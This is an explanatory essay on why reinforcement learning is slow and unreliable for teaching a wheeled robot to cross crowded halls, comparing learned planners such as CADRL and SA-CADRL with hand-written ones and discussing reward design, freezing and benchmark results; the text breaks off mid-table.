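# Why trial-and-error learning is slow and unreliable for robot behaviours that people find easy but cannot write down as rules

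## Trial-and-error learning and the example of a robot in a crowd

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The system is not given the correct actions, whereas in supervised learning a person labels examples with the right answers and the system learns to reproduce them. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) describes applications of trial-and-error learning in robotics, including walking on uneven ground, grasping, assembling parts and steering among moving obstacles.

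Trial-and-error learning appeals most for things that people do well without being able to say how. Someone can cross a station concourse at rush hour while reading a message, but would struggle to write down when they turned, by how much, and why. The same person can quickly see when a robot is doing it badly. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) makes use of this ability, because a reward can penalise bad crossings without anyone having to describe a good one. But learning this way is often slow and its results are often unreliable, and each of those complaints covers several different problems.

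### The hall as a learning problem

Suppose a team must get a wheeled robot across a busy hall, fifty metres from door to door, at 1.2 metres per second (about average walking pace), without hitting, blocking or startling anyone. These figures are based on a real experiment, in which Chen and colleagues sent a vehicle through a university building at that speed, among students changing lectures and visiting tourists. It drove to ten randomly chosen goals, on average more than 50 metres apart, and about ten people a minute came within two metres of it. A safety driver walked some five metres behind and never had to take over. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because a robot that needed help on one crossing in four would still complete ten in a row without help about 6% of the time. The task has not changed much since. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*,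 a 2026 paper, describes a robot that must reach its goal safely and efficiently through a dense, moving crowd that it can only partly observe.

To turn the hall into a learning problem, the team must decide what the robot observes and what it may do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe one version of this in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for a method they named CADRL. For each person nearby, the robot has five numbers: two for position, two for velocity and one for radius. It has the same five for itself, plus four that are available only to it, which are the two coordinates of its goal, its preferred speed and its heading. With one pedestrian, that makes fourteen numbers. The pedestrian also has a goal and a preferred speed, but no sensor measures them. Two people with the same position and velocity may be heading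 for different doors, and one of them may be about to cross the robot's path.

The action is a velocity, a direction and a speed for the next moment. The 2017 vehicle chose a new one ten times a second, so a fifty-metre crossing at full speed would take about 42 seconds and 420 decisions. The policy is the function that turns each observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, and learning consists of changing the numbers inside it.

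An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, here one crossing. After every step the robot receives a reward, a single number. CADRL used 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone, and 0 at all other moments (choosing these numbers well is a problem of its own). What the robot learns to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

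$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $t$ is the present step, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the step at which the episode ends, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The present reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on, so later rewards count for less. In an example from the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore gives the robot a reason to hurry, even without a separate reward for speed.

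Over a whole hall, the same discounting can make staying still score better than crossing. After 420 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for reaching the far door is worth about 0.015 at the start, while a collision in the first few seconds carries a penalty of nearly the full 0.25. If the chance of such a collision is above roughly 6%, a policy that never leaves the doorway has the higher return. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the distant reward is worth about 0.66 at the start. Shortening the task also reduces the discounting. On the 2017 vehicle, a conventional path planner picked a subgoal within five metres, and the learned policy only had to steer towards it. Five metres is about 42 decisions, and $0.99^{42}$ is also about 0.66.

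One more quantity is needed, because the return is known only once the episode is over and the robot has to choose now. The value function gives the return to expect from a state $s$ if the robot carries on with its present policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$$

Clear floor ahead has a high value, and a narrowing gap between two groups has a low one. CADRL used such estimates to steer. At each decision it compared 35 candidate velocities, predicting where everyone would be one second later if each person kept moving at their recent average velocity, and picked the candidate with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value.

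### One round of learning

CADRL did its learning in a simulator, and one round went as follows.

1. Act. Two simulated agents start from random positions and steer past each other. Usually each takes the velocity that looks best, but sometimes it takes a random one, in order to find out whether something else works better (this is exploration). The share of random choices began at one half and fell to one in ten over the first 400 episodes.
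2. Record. The program stores the states that both agents passed through.
3. Score. For every stored state it computes a target value from what happened afterwards.
4. Adjust. It draws a random batch from a large store of such records, old and new, and shifts the network's weights slightly so that its estimates move towards the targets.
5. Repeat, with new random positions.

Chen and colleagues first fitted the network to 500 trajectories from ORCA, a hand-written collision-avoidance method, which gave it rough starting estimates of how long a trip takes.

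A simple example shows how the adjusting step works. Suppose the robot meets someone head-on and can pass on the right or on the left, and its estimate of the return is 0.50 for both. It passes on the right and reaches its goal 15 steps later, for a return of 0.86. If each adjustment moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the estimate for the right rises to 0.54. Next time, the robot tries the left and hits someone after five steps, for a return of −0.24. The estimate for the left drops to 0.43, so the robot now prefers the right.

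Two crossings are very little evidence, though. Perhaps the person on the left stepped sideways without warning. If the same thing happens on the robot's next pass on the right, the estimate for the right falls from 0.54 to 0.46 and most of the preference disappears by chance, although neither action has become better or worse. Methods that skip the value estimates and directly raise or lower the probability of each action have the same trouble. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that REINFORCE, the basic version, has high variance because it relies on sampled outcomes. Averaging over many crossings reduces the effect of chance, but it takes time.

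### Three measures of slowness

A team that calls its training slow may mean the number of episodes, the hours of computing or the hours on a real robot.

Research papers usually count training in episodes. CADRL's estimates settled after about 800 episodes, and its 2017 successor, SA-CADRL ("socially aware" CADRL), ran for 3,000 when it trained with four agents at once. Both papers use "episode" for a batch of several simulated encounters, so the number of actual attempts was higher. Other papers count single steps. Ter and colleagues write that most algorithms need millions of interactions before the policy is even usable, and in the hall one million decisions is about 2,400 crossings. The number of episodes needed also depends on the reward. SA-CADRL's reward penalised certain positions relative to other agents, to teach it to pass on the right. It learned the habit within 700 episodes,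 but needed 1,250 when Chen and colleagues made the penalised regions 30% smaller.

The trial-and-error stage of CADRL took about two and a half hours per 1,000 episodes. SA-CADRL took two hours per 1,000 episodes with two agents and nine hours for 3,000 with four, so each episode took 50% longer with four agents than with two. All of this training happens before deployment, and once trained, the four-agent network picked an action in 8.7 milliseconds.

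Time on a real robot is scarcer than time in simulation. CADRL and SA-CADRL learned entirely in simulation, so they used no robot time for training. If the team in the hall had run 3,000 crossings on the real robot, it would have needed about 35 hours of driving, plus time for charging, repairs and trips back to the start. At ten people a minute, the robot would have had about 21,000 encounters within two metres. If it had explored on CADRL's schedule, half of its early choices would have been random.

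The three figures can change independently. A faster computer shortens the computing time but doesn't change the number of episodes. Training in a simulator doesn't involve the real robot or the public, and it may well use more episodes than would be practical in the hall.

### Three senses of unreliability

Training can fail, or produce a robot that behaves differently each time. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the penalised regions in SA-CADRL, learning could become unstable or diverge, meaning that the estimates never settled. Their other results are fairly reassuring. CADRL converged from three different sets of starting data, with less than 5% difference in the time to reach the goal, and repeated runs of SA-CADRL all arrived at the intended passing side on the test cases. But time to goal doesn't show which side the robot passes on, because passing someone on the left takes exactly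 as long as the mirror-image pass on the right. Two training runs can therefore produce the same times but different passing sides, which people in the hall would notice at once. The group reported in the 2017 paper that CADRL's passing habits depended largely on how the network was initialised and on which random cases it practised.

A robot may also do what the reward specifies rather than what the team meant. CADRL's basic reward covered only reaching the goal and keeping clear of others. Chen and colleagues found that an agent trained with it would frequently drive straight for its goal and leave the other agent to get out of the way. This crossing scores well because it is quick and avoids a collision, but in a hall the robot would be barging through. They added a penalty of 0.1 for cases in which one agent was delayed by less than a second while the other was delayed by more than two.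 Steadier training would not have solved the problem, since a perfectly repeatable procedure would produce the same barging every time.

A learned policy can also fail in situations that its training didn't cover. CADRL learned with two agents, and in tests with four it sometimes came within 0.1 metres of another agent, half the separation that its reward was meant to encourage. It reacted mainly to the nearest agent, so it could swerve away from one and towards another. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) describes a much newer system, which follows a chosen person through a crowd. In an unfamiliar simulated corridor, 26 metres by 4.5, with 20 pedestrians, its human-collision rate was 8.48%. Most of the alternatives tested did worse, and the paper calls this rate low, but a team responsible for a public hall could hardly accept it. The policy was most likely to fail in dense,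 fast-moving crowds, during sudden turns and near people walking close together, all of which are common in a university hall between lectures.

A learned policy can work outside its training conditions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) reports that, with more pedestrians than in training, its robot rarely collided or froze. A robot freezes when it stops because no path looks safe. A crowd test needs to measure both, because a robot that stands still can score well on collisions alone. The test varied the density of the crowd, though, and a real hall can differ from the training environment in other ways too.

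## Deciding whether to write rules or to learn

The problems described so far all come with learning, so the team has good reason to ask whether it could avoid learning. Roboticists have worked on moving machines among people since the 1990s, and many of their programs are hand-written controllers, in which engineers wrote the rules or equations of motion themselves. Such a program needs no training episodes, and when it goes wrong an engineer can look for the rule that caused the failure. The usual reason for learning instead is that nobody can write the rules for moving through a crowd, though this is true of only some parts of the crossing.

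### Why some skills resist rules

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has been improving sight and movement for a very long time, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000 years. The older skills therefore work well and mostly outside awareness, so people mistake them for simple ones. The fact that a student can easily cross a hall is not evidence that it is easy to program a robot to do the same.

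The team can't use Moravec's paradox to predict how hard a particular skill will be, or whether learning will be easier than writing rules. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on, and can't be used to predict which problems will turn out to be hard.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi made a different point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." This is why interviewing the students about how they cross would give the team incomplete rules, such as "keep right" and "don't walk between friends".

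Walkers may follow a rule they can't describe, and an observer with a camera might find it. The robot also doesn't have to cross as people do, as long as the result is acceptable. Learning still requires people to spell out what they want, because somebody has to write the reward, as Chen and colleagues at MIT did to make their robot pass on the right.

### Three ways to write the rules

The dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun published in 1997, lists the speeds and turning rates that the robot's motors can reach within a fraction of a second, discards any that would leave too little room to stop before an obstacle, and scores the rest for progress, clearance and speed. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) describes it as the default in ROS, a widely used software system for robots. The basic method treats people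 as stationary obstacles, but someone walking at 1.2 metres per second moves about 0.6 metres, a full body width, in half a second. Frequent replanning corrects for this when few people are about, but in a crowd the robot keeps avoiding places that people have already left.

Helbing and Molnár's social force model (1995) began as a description of pedestrians. It treats a walker as if the goal were pulling and everybody else were pushing. In a common simplified form, the acceleration is

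$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{v_0\,\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \sum_j A\,e^{-d_j/B}\,\mathbf{n}_j$$

The first term moves the current velocity $\mathbf{v}$ towards the preferred speed $v_0$ in the goal's direction $\mathbf{e}$, over a time of roughly $\tau$. The second term pushes the robot away from each person $j$, in the direction $\mathbf{n}_j$. $A$ sets the strength of the push, and $B$ sets how quickly it fades as the gap $d_j$ grows. If $B$ is 0.3 metres, the push drops by about 63% for every extra 0.3 metres.

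The model relies mainly on the distance between two people, and this can fail in quite simple situations. If somebody is standing exactly in the robot's path, the push points straight back and the robot halts where the two terms cancel. A small random nudge would get it moving again, but not necessarily towards the side that people expect. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, write that the model predicts simulated crowds well but fails in real dense ones. They show one pedestrian who walks towards three others without slowing, because he anticipates that a space will open between them, and another who slows down to let someone through. A push that depends only on distance can't produce either behaviour. The model also needs a lot of tuning. Trautman and Patel count $4n+1$ adjustable numbers for $n$ people, so 41 for a group of ten, and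 values that suit one crowd may not suit the next.

ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which supplied the starting trajectories for CADRL, assumes that both parties will act to avoid a collision. For each pair, it works out which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, finds the smallest change in relative velocity that prevents it, and assigns half of that change to each side. Suppose the robot and a pedestrian need to change their relative sideways speed by 0.4 metres per second to pass clear of each other. ORCA makes the robot change its own by 0.2 and relies on the pedestrian for the other 0.2. Two robots running ORCA will both do this, but a pedestrian reading a message won't, and the robot then has to make up the missing half later, when there is less room. *Following Is All You Need* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ORCA tended to pass close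 to people in tests, and attributes this to the assumption that people will do half the avoiding.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that plans several seconds ahead has to predict where people will be, and cautious planning can bring it to a standstill. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this as the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops or makes needless detours because its planner classes every path through a crowd as unsafe. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) also count a robot as frozen if it swings back and forth between two directions without getting anywhere.

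A single pedestrian is enough. Suppose one is standing in the middle of a 4-metre-wide corridor leading off the hall, and the robot and pedestrian each have a radius of 0.3 metres. The robot's centre can get no closer than 0.3 metres to the wall, so the two centres can be at most 1.7 metres apart when the robot passes. Subtracting the two radii leaves a gap of at most 1.1 metres between the bodies.

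The planner doesn't know whether the pedestrian will stay there. It represents its uncertainty as a standard deviation that grows by 0.3 metres for every second it looks ahead, and it keeps a margin of two standard deviations. The robot can pass only if

$$0.6 + 2 \times 0.3\,t \;\le\; 1.7$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds until it draws level. This gives $t \le 1.83$. At 1.2 metres per second the robot covers 2.2 metres in that time, so a pedestrian further away than this closes the corridor as far as the planner is concerned. From 5 metres away, the robot would need 4.2 seconds to draw level. The margin would then be 2.5 metres on either side, and the corridor would have to be 6.8 metres wide.

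The team could reduce the margin to one standard deviation, which keeps the corridor open for 3.7 seconds. But if the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the pedestrian has moved beyond the margin towards the robot's side rises from about 2% to 16%. The team could also shorten the planner's look-ahead. With a limit of 1.5 seconds the corridor never closes, but the robot plans only 1.8 metres at a time and may steer into a situation that it should have foreseen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, argue that no fixed look-ahead suits every crowd, since a short one makes a robot miss later problems and a long one makes it too cautious. A third option is to hold the planner's uncertainty constant at the level of its sensor noise, because the robot will soon replan with new measurements. Du Toit and Burdick did this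 in 2012, and it would open the corridor here. Trautman and Patel report that limiting the uncertainty in this way still doesn't prevent freezing in general.

The reason is easier to see in an example with no uncertainty. Four people walk side by side down the same corridor towards the robot, which is 0.6 metres wide. The gaps between them are 0.4 metres wide, and the gaps at the walls are 0.2. The planner has a perfect forecast of the path each person would take if the robot weren't there. That forecast contains no gap the robot can use, now or later, so the planner stops or turns back. Yet if the two people in the middle each moved 0.2 metres aside, as people generally do, a gap of 0.8 metres would open. A more accurate forecast of the same kind can't help, because it leaves out how people respond to the robot. Fan and colleagues also conclude that a planner that doesn't account for cooperation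 will choose a drastic evasive manoeuvre even when it has everyone else's exact path.

Trautman, Ma, Krause and Murray tested this on a real robot in a six-month cafeteria study, published in 2013. According to Trautman and Patel, planning for the robot and the people as if they moved independently made the robot halt frequently and cut safety threefold. Trautman worked on both papers, so this is not an outside assessment. Safety can fall even when the robot stops often, because it also makes evasive manoeuvres, and in a congested space a sudden detour around one person can lead straight into another.

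The dynamic window approach behaved in much this way when Trautman and Patel tested it on video-recorded pedestrians. They removed one person at a time from the recording and gave the planner that person's start and goal, so at least one route existed. Over 181 runs of about 10 metres, the dynamic window approach came within 0.21 metres of somebody in 24% of runs, closer than any two people in the recording had come to each other. Its path was more than a quarter longer than the removed person's in 48% of runs, and 4.1 times as long in the worst case. Trautman and Patel's own hand-written planner, which models people and robot as adjusting to each other, came that close in 5% of runs and took a path more than a quarter longer in 1%. A learned planner came that close in 17% of runs, little better than the dynamic window approach, though it rarely took detours. Recorded people can't react to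 a robot, and Trautman and Patel accept that such a test can rule a planner out but can't show that it will work.

Writing cooperation into a planner takes a lot of computation, because everyone's choices depend on everyone else's. If each person can step in eight directions, $n$ people over $T$ steps have $8^{nT}$ possible joint movements. For five people and four steps that is about $10^{18}$, far too many to check one by one, so Trautman and Patel's planner searches for good joint movements near the most likely ones. It replans in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. They also write that very little is known about what form a model of cooperation should take, which is probably the best argument for learning one. A robot that counts on people to make room will sometimes meet someone who doesn't, so the model has to be right about individuals as well as crowds.

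### The case for writing the rules

Walking is a clear example of the old, unconscious skills Moravec described, but engineers got legged robots to walk with written equations before reinforcement learning took over much of that work. They didn't need to know how people walk, because they could get the rules from mechanics. They modelled the robot's masses, joints and feet, and had the controller calculate, many times a second, which forces on the ground would keep the body upright and moving. A controller for the hall also has to deal with how strangers react to the robot, and there are no equally reliable equations for that.

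Even so, pedestrians may follow simpler rules than they are able to report. In 2011 Moussaïd, Helbing and Theraulaz proposed a model with two rules. A walker heads in the direction that allows the most direct route to the destination, given the visible obstacles, and keeps a speed that leaves enough time to stop before the nearest one. Crowds simulated with these rules form lanes when people walk in opposite directions, and stop-and-go waves when they are packed tightly, as real crowds do. Researchers used observation and modelling to find rules that no pedestrian could have dictated, so people's inability to state what they know (Polanyi's paradox) is a weaker reason to choose learning. However, a model that reproduces crowd patterns can still fail the stricter test of getting one robot past one hesitant person.

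Liao and colleagues (2025) avoid writing down the social skill. Their robot finds a person who is going its way and follows them, so that somebody who already has the tacit knowledge makes the difficult decisions. The rules for choosing whom to follow are short. A candidate must be in clear view, ahead of the robot and heading within 45 degrees of its goal, and scores higher for being close and for walking at about the right speed. The robot then aims for a point 0.8 metres from the leader, on whichever side is furthest from other people, and a plain social force planner takes it there. It changes leaders when it finds a better one. Hand-written scores like these can give odd results. With a preferred speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person walking 10% too fast gets 0.9 for speed and a person walking 10% too slowly gets −0.1.

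Liao and colleagues tested this on drone recordings of three outdoor scenes with pedestrians, bicycles and cars. They let each run continue after a collision and counted the frames, at 30 per second, in which the robot overlapped with something. For the most crowded stretch of each scene, the averages over 100 runs were:

| Method | Promenade | Crossing | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach | 114.8 | 182.6 | 141.6 |
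| Social force model | 50.1 | 234.1 | 77.2 |
| ORCA | 43.1 | 80.1 | 53.1 |
| Following a person | 1.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

A policy trained by reinforcement learning did worse than any of these on the promenade, at 606 frames, largely because it ran into a wall.

The table somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Every planner treated each road user as a disc with a radius of 0.5 metres, but the counts in the table use the real dimensions of bicycles and cars, which the planners didn't have. When the counts use the discs instead, ORCA's figures fall to 8.0, 0.0 and 2.9, against 0.3, 0.0 and 0.5 for following. Following still does better, but by a much smaller margin, and part of its advantage in the table exists because human leaders keep well away from cars.

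The robot also travelled 150 metres along a crowded campus corridor, at up to 1 metre per second, and met more than 40 people without a collision. It kept to the left, as the people around it did, although nobody had programmed it to. The method's weakness is that it needs a leader to follow. If a dense crowd is coming the other way, as might happen when a lecture ends, the robot has no leader and can use only the social force model.

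### Contests between written and learned planners

A team that publishes a new planner usually also chooses what to compare it with, so contests with common rules provide better evidence than most individual results. The BARN Challenge (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) has run at a large robotics conference every year since 2022. All teams use the same wheeled robot, which must get through a dense obstacle course without touching anything. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the third contest, whose final took place on three courses built from 120 cardboard boxes.

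A learned planner from the Korean institute KAIST won, with six successes in the nine runs that counted. Two hand-written planners, one of them based on the dynamic window approach, had five each. The learned planner was also faster on the two easier courses, averaging 30 and 35 seconds compared with 72 and 89 for the runner-up. On the hardest course, the learned planner failed all five attempts. Only the dynamic-window planner completed that course, succeeding three times at about two minutes a run.

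This result does not count much against hand-written methods, because the winner had learned by copying one. The KAIST team trained its network, without trial and error, to reproduce the decisions of the planner that had won in 2023. The team added random disturbances to the recorded runs so that the network would also learn to recover from errors. For the final, the team added a safety filter, a separate hand-written program that slowed, turned or reversed the robot when a collision was imminent.

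The organisers' page for the BARN Challenge (2026) lists IN2BOT, EW-Glab and Team Robo as the top three in the latest contest, held in Vienna in 2026. The organisers still write that mobile robots collide or get stuck in many situations. The main courses test the geometric part of the hall problem, squeezing through gaps, but they don't test how a robot moves among people who make room for it, because the obstacles are objects such as cardboard boxes that stay still.

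Other road users do move in nuPlan, a benchmark for self-driving cars built on recorded traffic. An open-loop test measures how closely a planner's predicted path matches what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its decisions affect what happens next. *Mosaic*, a 2026 paper on combining rule-based and learned planners, says the closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and other items that add up to at most 100, and that a serious safety violation reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero.

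*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based method more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in the closed-loop test. The method, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. PDM-Closed, a stronger planner built on it, simulates several candidate paths with different speeds and positions in the lane, then takes the one with the best score. The learned planners had done well in the open-loop test, but most of them had learned by imitating recorded drivers. In closed-loop driving, a small error puts the car in a position no recorded driver was in, where the next error is likely to be larger.

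There were reasons to discount the result even then. In the closed-loop test with reactive traffic, the surrounding cars also follow the Intelligent Driver Model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, acknowledges that this may give a planner based on the same model an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed also rates its candidate paths with a measure similar to the benchmark's score, which is another possible advantage.

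Reinforcement learning has since caught up. *CaRL* (2025) trained a policy by trial and error that scored 93.9 with replayed traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, and claims it is the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both. The best openly available imitation method was still 10 points behind PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. The 2023 result was therefore mainly evidence against imitating recorded drivers, and weaker evidence about trial and error. Scores also depend on how traffic is simulated. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested planners with a different simulation of reactive traffic, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that its planner, RAD, clearly outperforms PDM-Closed and recent hybrids by replanning as it goes, whereas PDM-Closed has a fixed structure.

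Neither contest closely resembles the hall. Cars have lanes, speed limits and right of way, and the highway code already covers much of what a good driver does. This should favour written rules, yet learned planners now perform as well. But nuPlan has had years of work and a large stock of recorded traffic, which a team with one robot and one hall lacks. The finding most applicable to the hall is that results depend on how other road users behave, because a planner that does well against simulated people may only have matched the simulator's assumptions about them.

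### Which parts to write and which to learn

The team can write rules for some of the robot's behaviours and have it learn others. Stopping distances, the clearance from walls and the route from door to door follow from measurements and geometry. A hand-written program handles them well and an engineer can check it, so there is no benefit in having the robot learn them through collisions. The MIT vehicle divided the work this way, with a conventional planner for subgoals.

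Learning is worthwhile when success depends on how people respond, observers can tell a good encounter from a bad one but can't write down the difference, and the robot can make its mistakes somewhere harmless. The case for learning is much weaker if any of these conditions is missing. For example, without a believable simulation of the people in the hall, the robot would either learn from simulated people who behave differently from the real ones or have to practise on the public.

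The choice also depends on crowd density. At ten close encounters a minute, the robot meets about seven people per crossing, usually not all at once, and a written planner may manage that well. In packed conditions, the planner has to count on people making room. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) consider freezing hard to avoid completely above a certain density unless people cooperate. They aimed only to reduce it in crowds of up to about one person per square metre. Their system puts a written layer on top of a learned policy. This layer predicts where the people who might block the robot are heading, marks out the zone where the robot could get stuck, and turns it away in time. They report more than 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in difficult scenarios.

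Shi and colleagues combine rules and learning in the opposite way. A written planner drives the robot and enforces the safety distances, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning only sets how far ahead the planner looks. A second network, trained in simulation, estimates which pedestrians are likely to cooperate, and the robot keeps further away from those who aren't. Compared with the best alternatives they tested, this halved collisions and shortened the trip by 19%. A bad choice by the learned part can make the robot too cautious or stop it looking far enough ahead, but the written planner still applies its distance limits. However, the robot can only do what the written planner could have done with some choice of look-ahead.

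For the hall, it makes sense to build the written planner first and run it at quiet and busy times, with a person ready to stop it, recording how often it freezes and how close it comes to people. If it works well throughout, the team doesn't need to train a policy. If it fails only between lectures, the team knows which encounters the robot needs to learn and can use the recorded results as a baseline for the learned policy to beat. *Parting with Misconceptions* found that most research on learned driving had compared learned planners only with each other, not with written ones.

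## Stating what the robot should do

Once the team has picked the encounters that the robot should learn, it uses the reward in reinforcement learning to define what counts as handling them well. The team has to decide how bad a collision is compared with a delay, and how long a detour is worth making to be polite, though it does not have to describe how to walk through a crowd. Pedestrians make these trade-offs without putting numbers on them, but the team has to choose numbers in advance, and the robot will then act on them in situations the team did not consider.

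### What a collision is worth

Suppose the reward deducts 0.01 for every second of the crossing and a penalty $C$ for every collision. The robot comes to a narrowing gap between two groups. Pushing through saves 4 seconds compared with waiting, but there is a probability $p$ that it bumps into somebody. To keep the sum simple, assume that the robot carries on after a collision, so that the penalty is all it loses. Pushing through then has the higher expected return whenever

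$$p\,C < 0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$$

With a risk of 1% and CADRL's penalty of 0.25, the left side is 0.0025 and the best policy is to go through the gap. At that risk, the robot waits only if the penalty exceeds 4. With a penalty of 100, it refuses any such gap with a risk above 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

| Collision penalty | Delay that costs as much as one collision | Highest risk worth taking to save 4 seconds |
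|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 seconds | 16% |
| 4 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.04% |

Most people in the hall would probably consider being hit by a robot worse than delaying it by 25 seconds. A penalty of 100 treats collisions as more serious, but it can bring back the freezing robot problem. Suppose the reward for arriving is 1 and each attempt ends after two minutes. A 42-second crossing scores 0.58 before any collisions, compared with −1.2 for standing in the doorway until time runs out, a difference of 1.78. If each of the seven or so close encounters on the way carries a 0.3% risk of collision, the expected penalty is 2.1. This is greater than the benefit of crossing, so the best policy is to stay in the doorway.

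A penalty somewhere in between would suit the hall better. To find it, the team has to decide how many minutes of delay a collision is worth. That depends on how serious the collision is, but the penalty here is the same for brushing a sleeve as for knocking over someone on crutches. Separate penalties would help, but the team would have to choose each of them too. The robot also needs accurate estimates of risk. With a penalty of 100, its decision depends on whether a gap carries a risk of 0.02% or 0.2%, and telling the two apart would take thousands of similar encounters.

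Chen and colleagues, who chose the collision penalty of 0.25, used discounting rather than a penalty for each second to make their robot hurry, so the trade-off between time and collision risk is harder to see. For a robot five metres, or 42 decisions, from its subgoal, with $\gamma = 0.99$, arriving without a wait is worth 0.66 and arriving 4 seconds later is worth 0.44. If a collision ends the attempt, the robot loses the 0.66 as well as the 0.25, and the best policy takes the gap at any risk below about 24%.

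The robot seldom faces such a stark choice. When Chen and colleagues tested CADRL in simulation in 2017, an encounter with one other agent delayed it by only a quarter of a second on average, because both agents moved aside. When avoiding people adds so little time, even a small penalty is enough to make the robot avoid them. The size of the penalty matters when safety and speed conflict, and the team worries most about those encounters.

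Even a very short reward formula can contain a mistake. For near misses, where the gap $d$ is under 0.2 metres, Chen and colleagues printed the formula $-0.1 - d/2$. This gives a penalty of 0.105 for passing someone at 1 centimetre and 0.195 for passing at 19 centimetres, although the closer pass should get the larger penalty. The formula may contain a misprint, since a plus sign would give sensible values. But a robot trained on the printed version would still learn from it, and the training program would report no error.

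### Penalising bad manners

Manners are harder to define than collisions, which are easy to recognise. In a 2017 MIT study, Chen and colleagues only had to specify what breaks a norm, which is much easier than specifying how people walk.

The earlier CADRL agents had already developed passing habits that nobody specified. Two identical agents swapping places each kept to the right, but two agents of different sizes and speeds each kept to the left. Both ways are equally quick, so a small penalty on one side is enough to determine which one the robot learns.

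SA-CADRL's reward adds such a penalty. At every step, the program deducts a fixed amount if the nearest agent is in one of three zones. The zones are defined from the robot's point of view, with "ahead" meaning towards the robot's goal.

| Encounter | Position of the other agent | Movement of the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 to 4 m ahead, up to 2 m to the right | Towards the robot, within 45° of head-on |
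| Overtaking | Up to 3 m ahead, up to 1 m to the left | The same way as the robot, within 45°, but slower |
| Crossing | Within 2 m | Towards the robot's right, at 45° to 135° to its heading, with the two turning around each other in the wrong direction |

If an oncoming person is on the robot's right, the robot is about to pass on the left, and if a slower person is on its left, it is about to overtake on the right. The passing and crossing zones don't apply within 3 metres of the goal, presumably so that the robot can still reach a goal on the "wrong" side. Reversing the zones produces a robot for places where people keep left, and the group trained both versions.

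The zones don't have to be exact. The behaviour the designers want lies outside them, so their size had little effect on the finished policy as long as training settled. Size had more effect on training itself. Training took at most 700 episodes with the zones in the table but 1,250 with zones 30% smaller, probably because the robot entered the smaller zones less often and so had fewer chances to learn from the penalty. Larger zones could make training diverge.

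The group also had to help the robot discover which side to pass on. A path can be a few hundred steps long, and an occasional random action doesn't turn a pass on the left into a pass on the right. The program therefore mirrored some of the recorded paths so that the network learned the value of both versions. Without this, policies could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. Most of the practice was also too easy, since at least 90% of the random cases needed little more than driving straight ahead. The program therefore stored the attempts that ended in a collision separately and drew on them for every update. Even so, the four-agent training took nine hours.

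Mirroring works because the simulated agents have no preferred side of their own. The team couldn't mirror recordings from the hall, because they would then show people keeping left.

Chen and colleagues then tested the policies on 200 random cases, which they balanced between left and right by adding mirror images. The table gives the percentage of right-handed behaviour and the average time lost compared with driving straight to the goal.

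| Agents | Method | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ORCA | 55 | 49 | 50 | 0.46 s |
| 2 | CADRL | 63 | 62 | 57 | 0.25 s |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, no norm penalty | 90 | 68 | 37 | 0.27 s |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 2 | 15 | 14 | 0.30 s |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 98 | 85 | 83 | 0.31 s |
| 4 | ORCA | 54 | 50 | 52 | 0.86 s |
| 4 | CADRL | 69 | 59 | 54 | 0.41 s |
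| 4 | SA-CADRL, no norm penalty | 67 | 67 | 38 | 0.44 s |
| 4 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 17 | 33 | 27 | 0.49 s |
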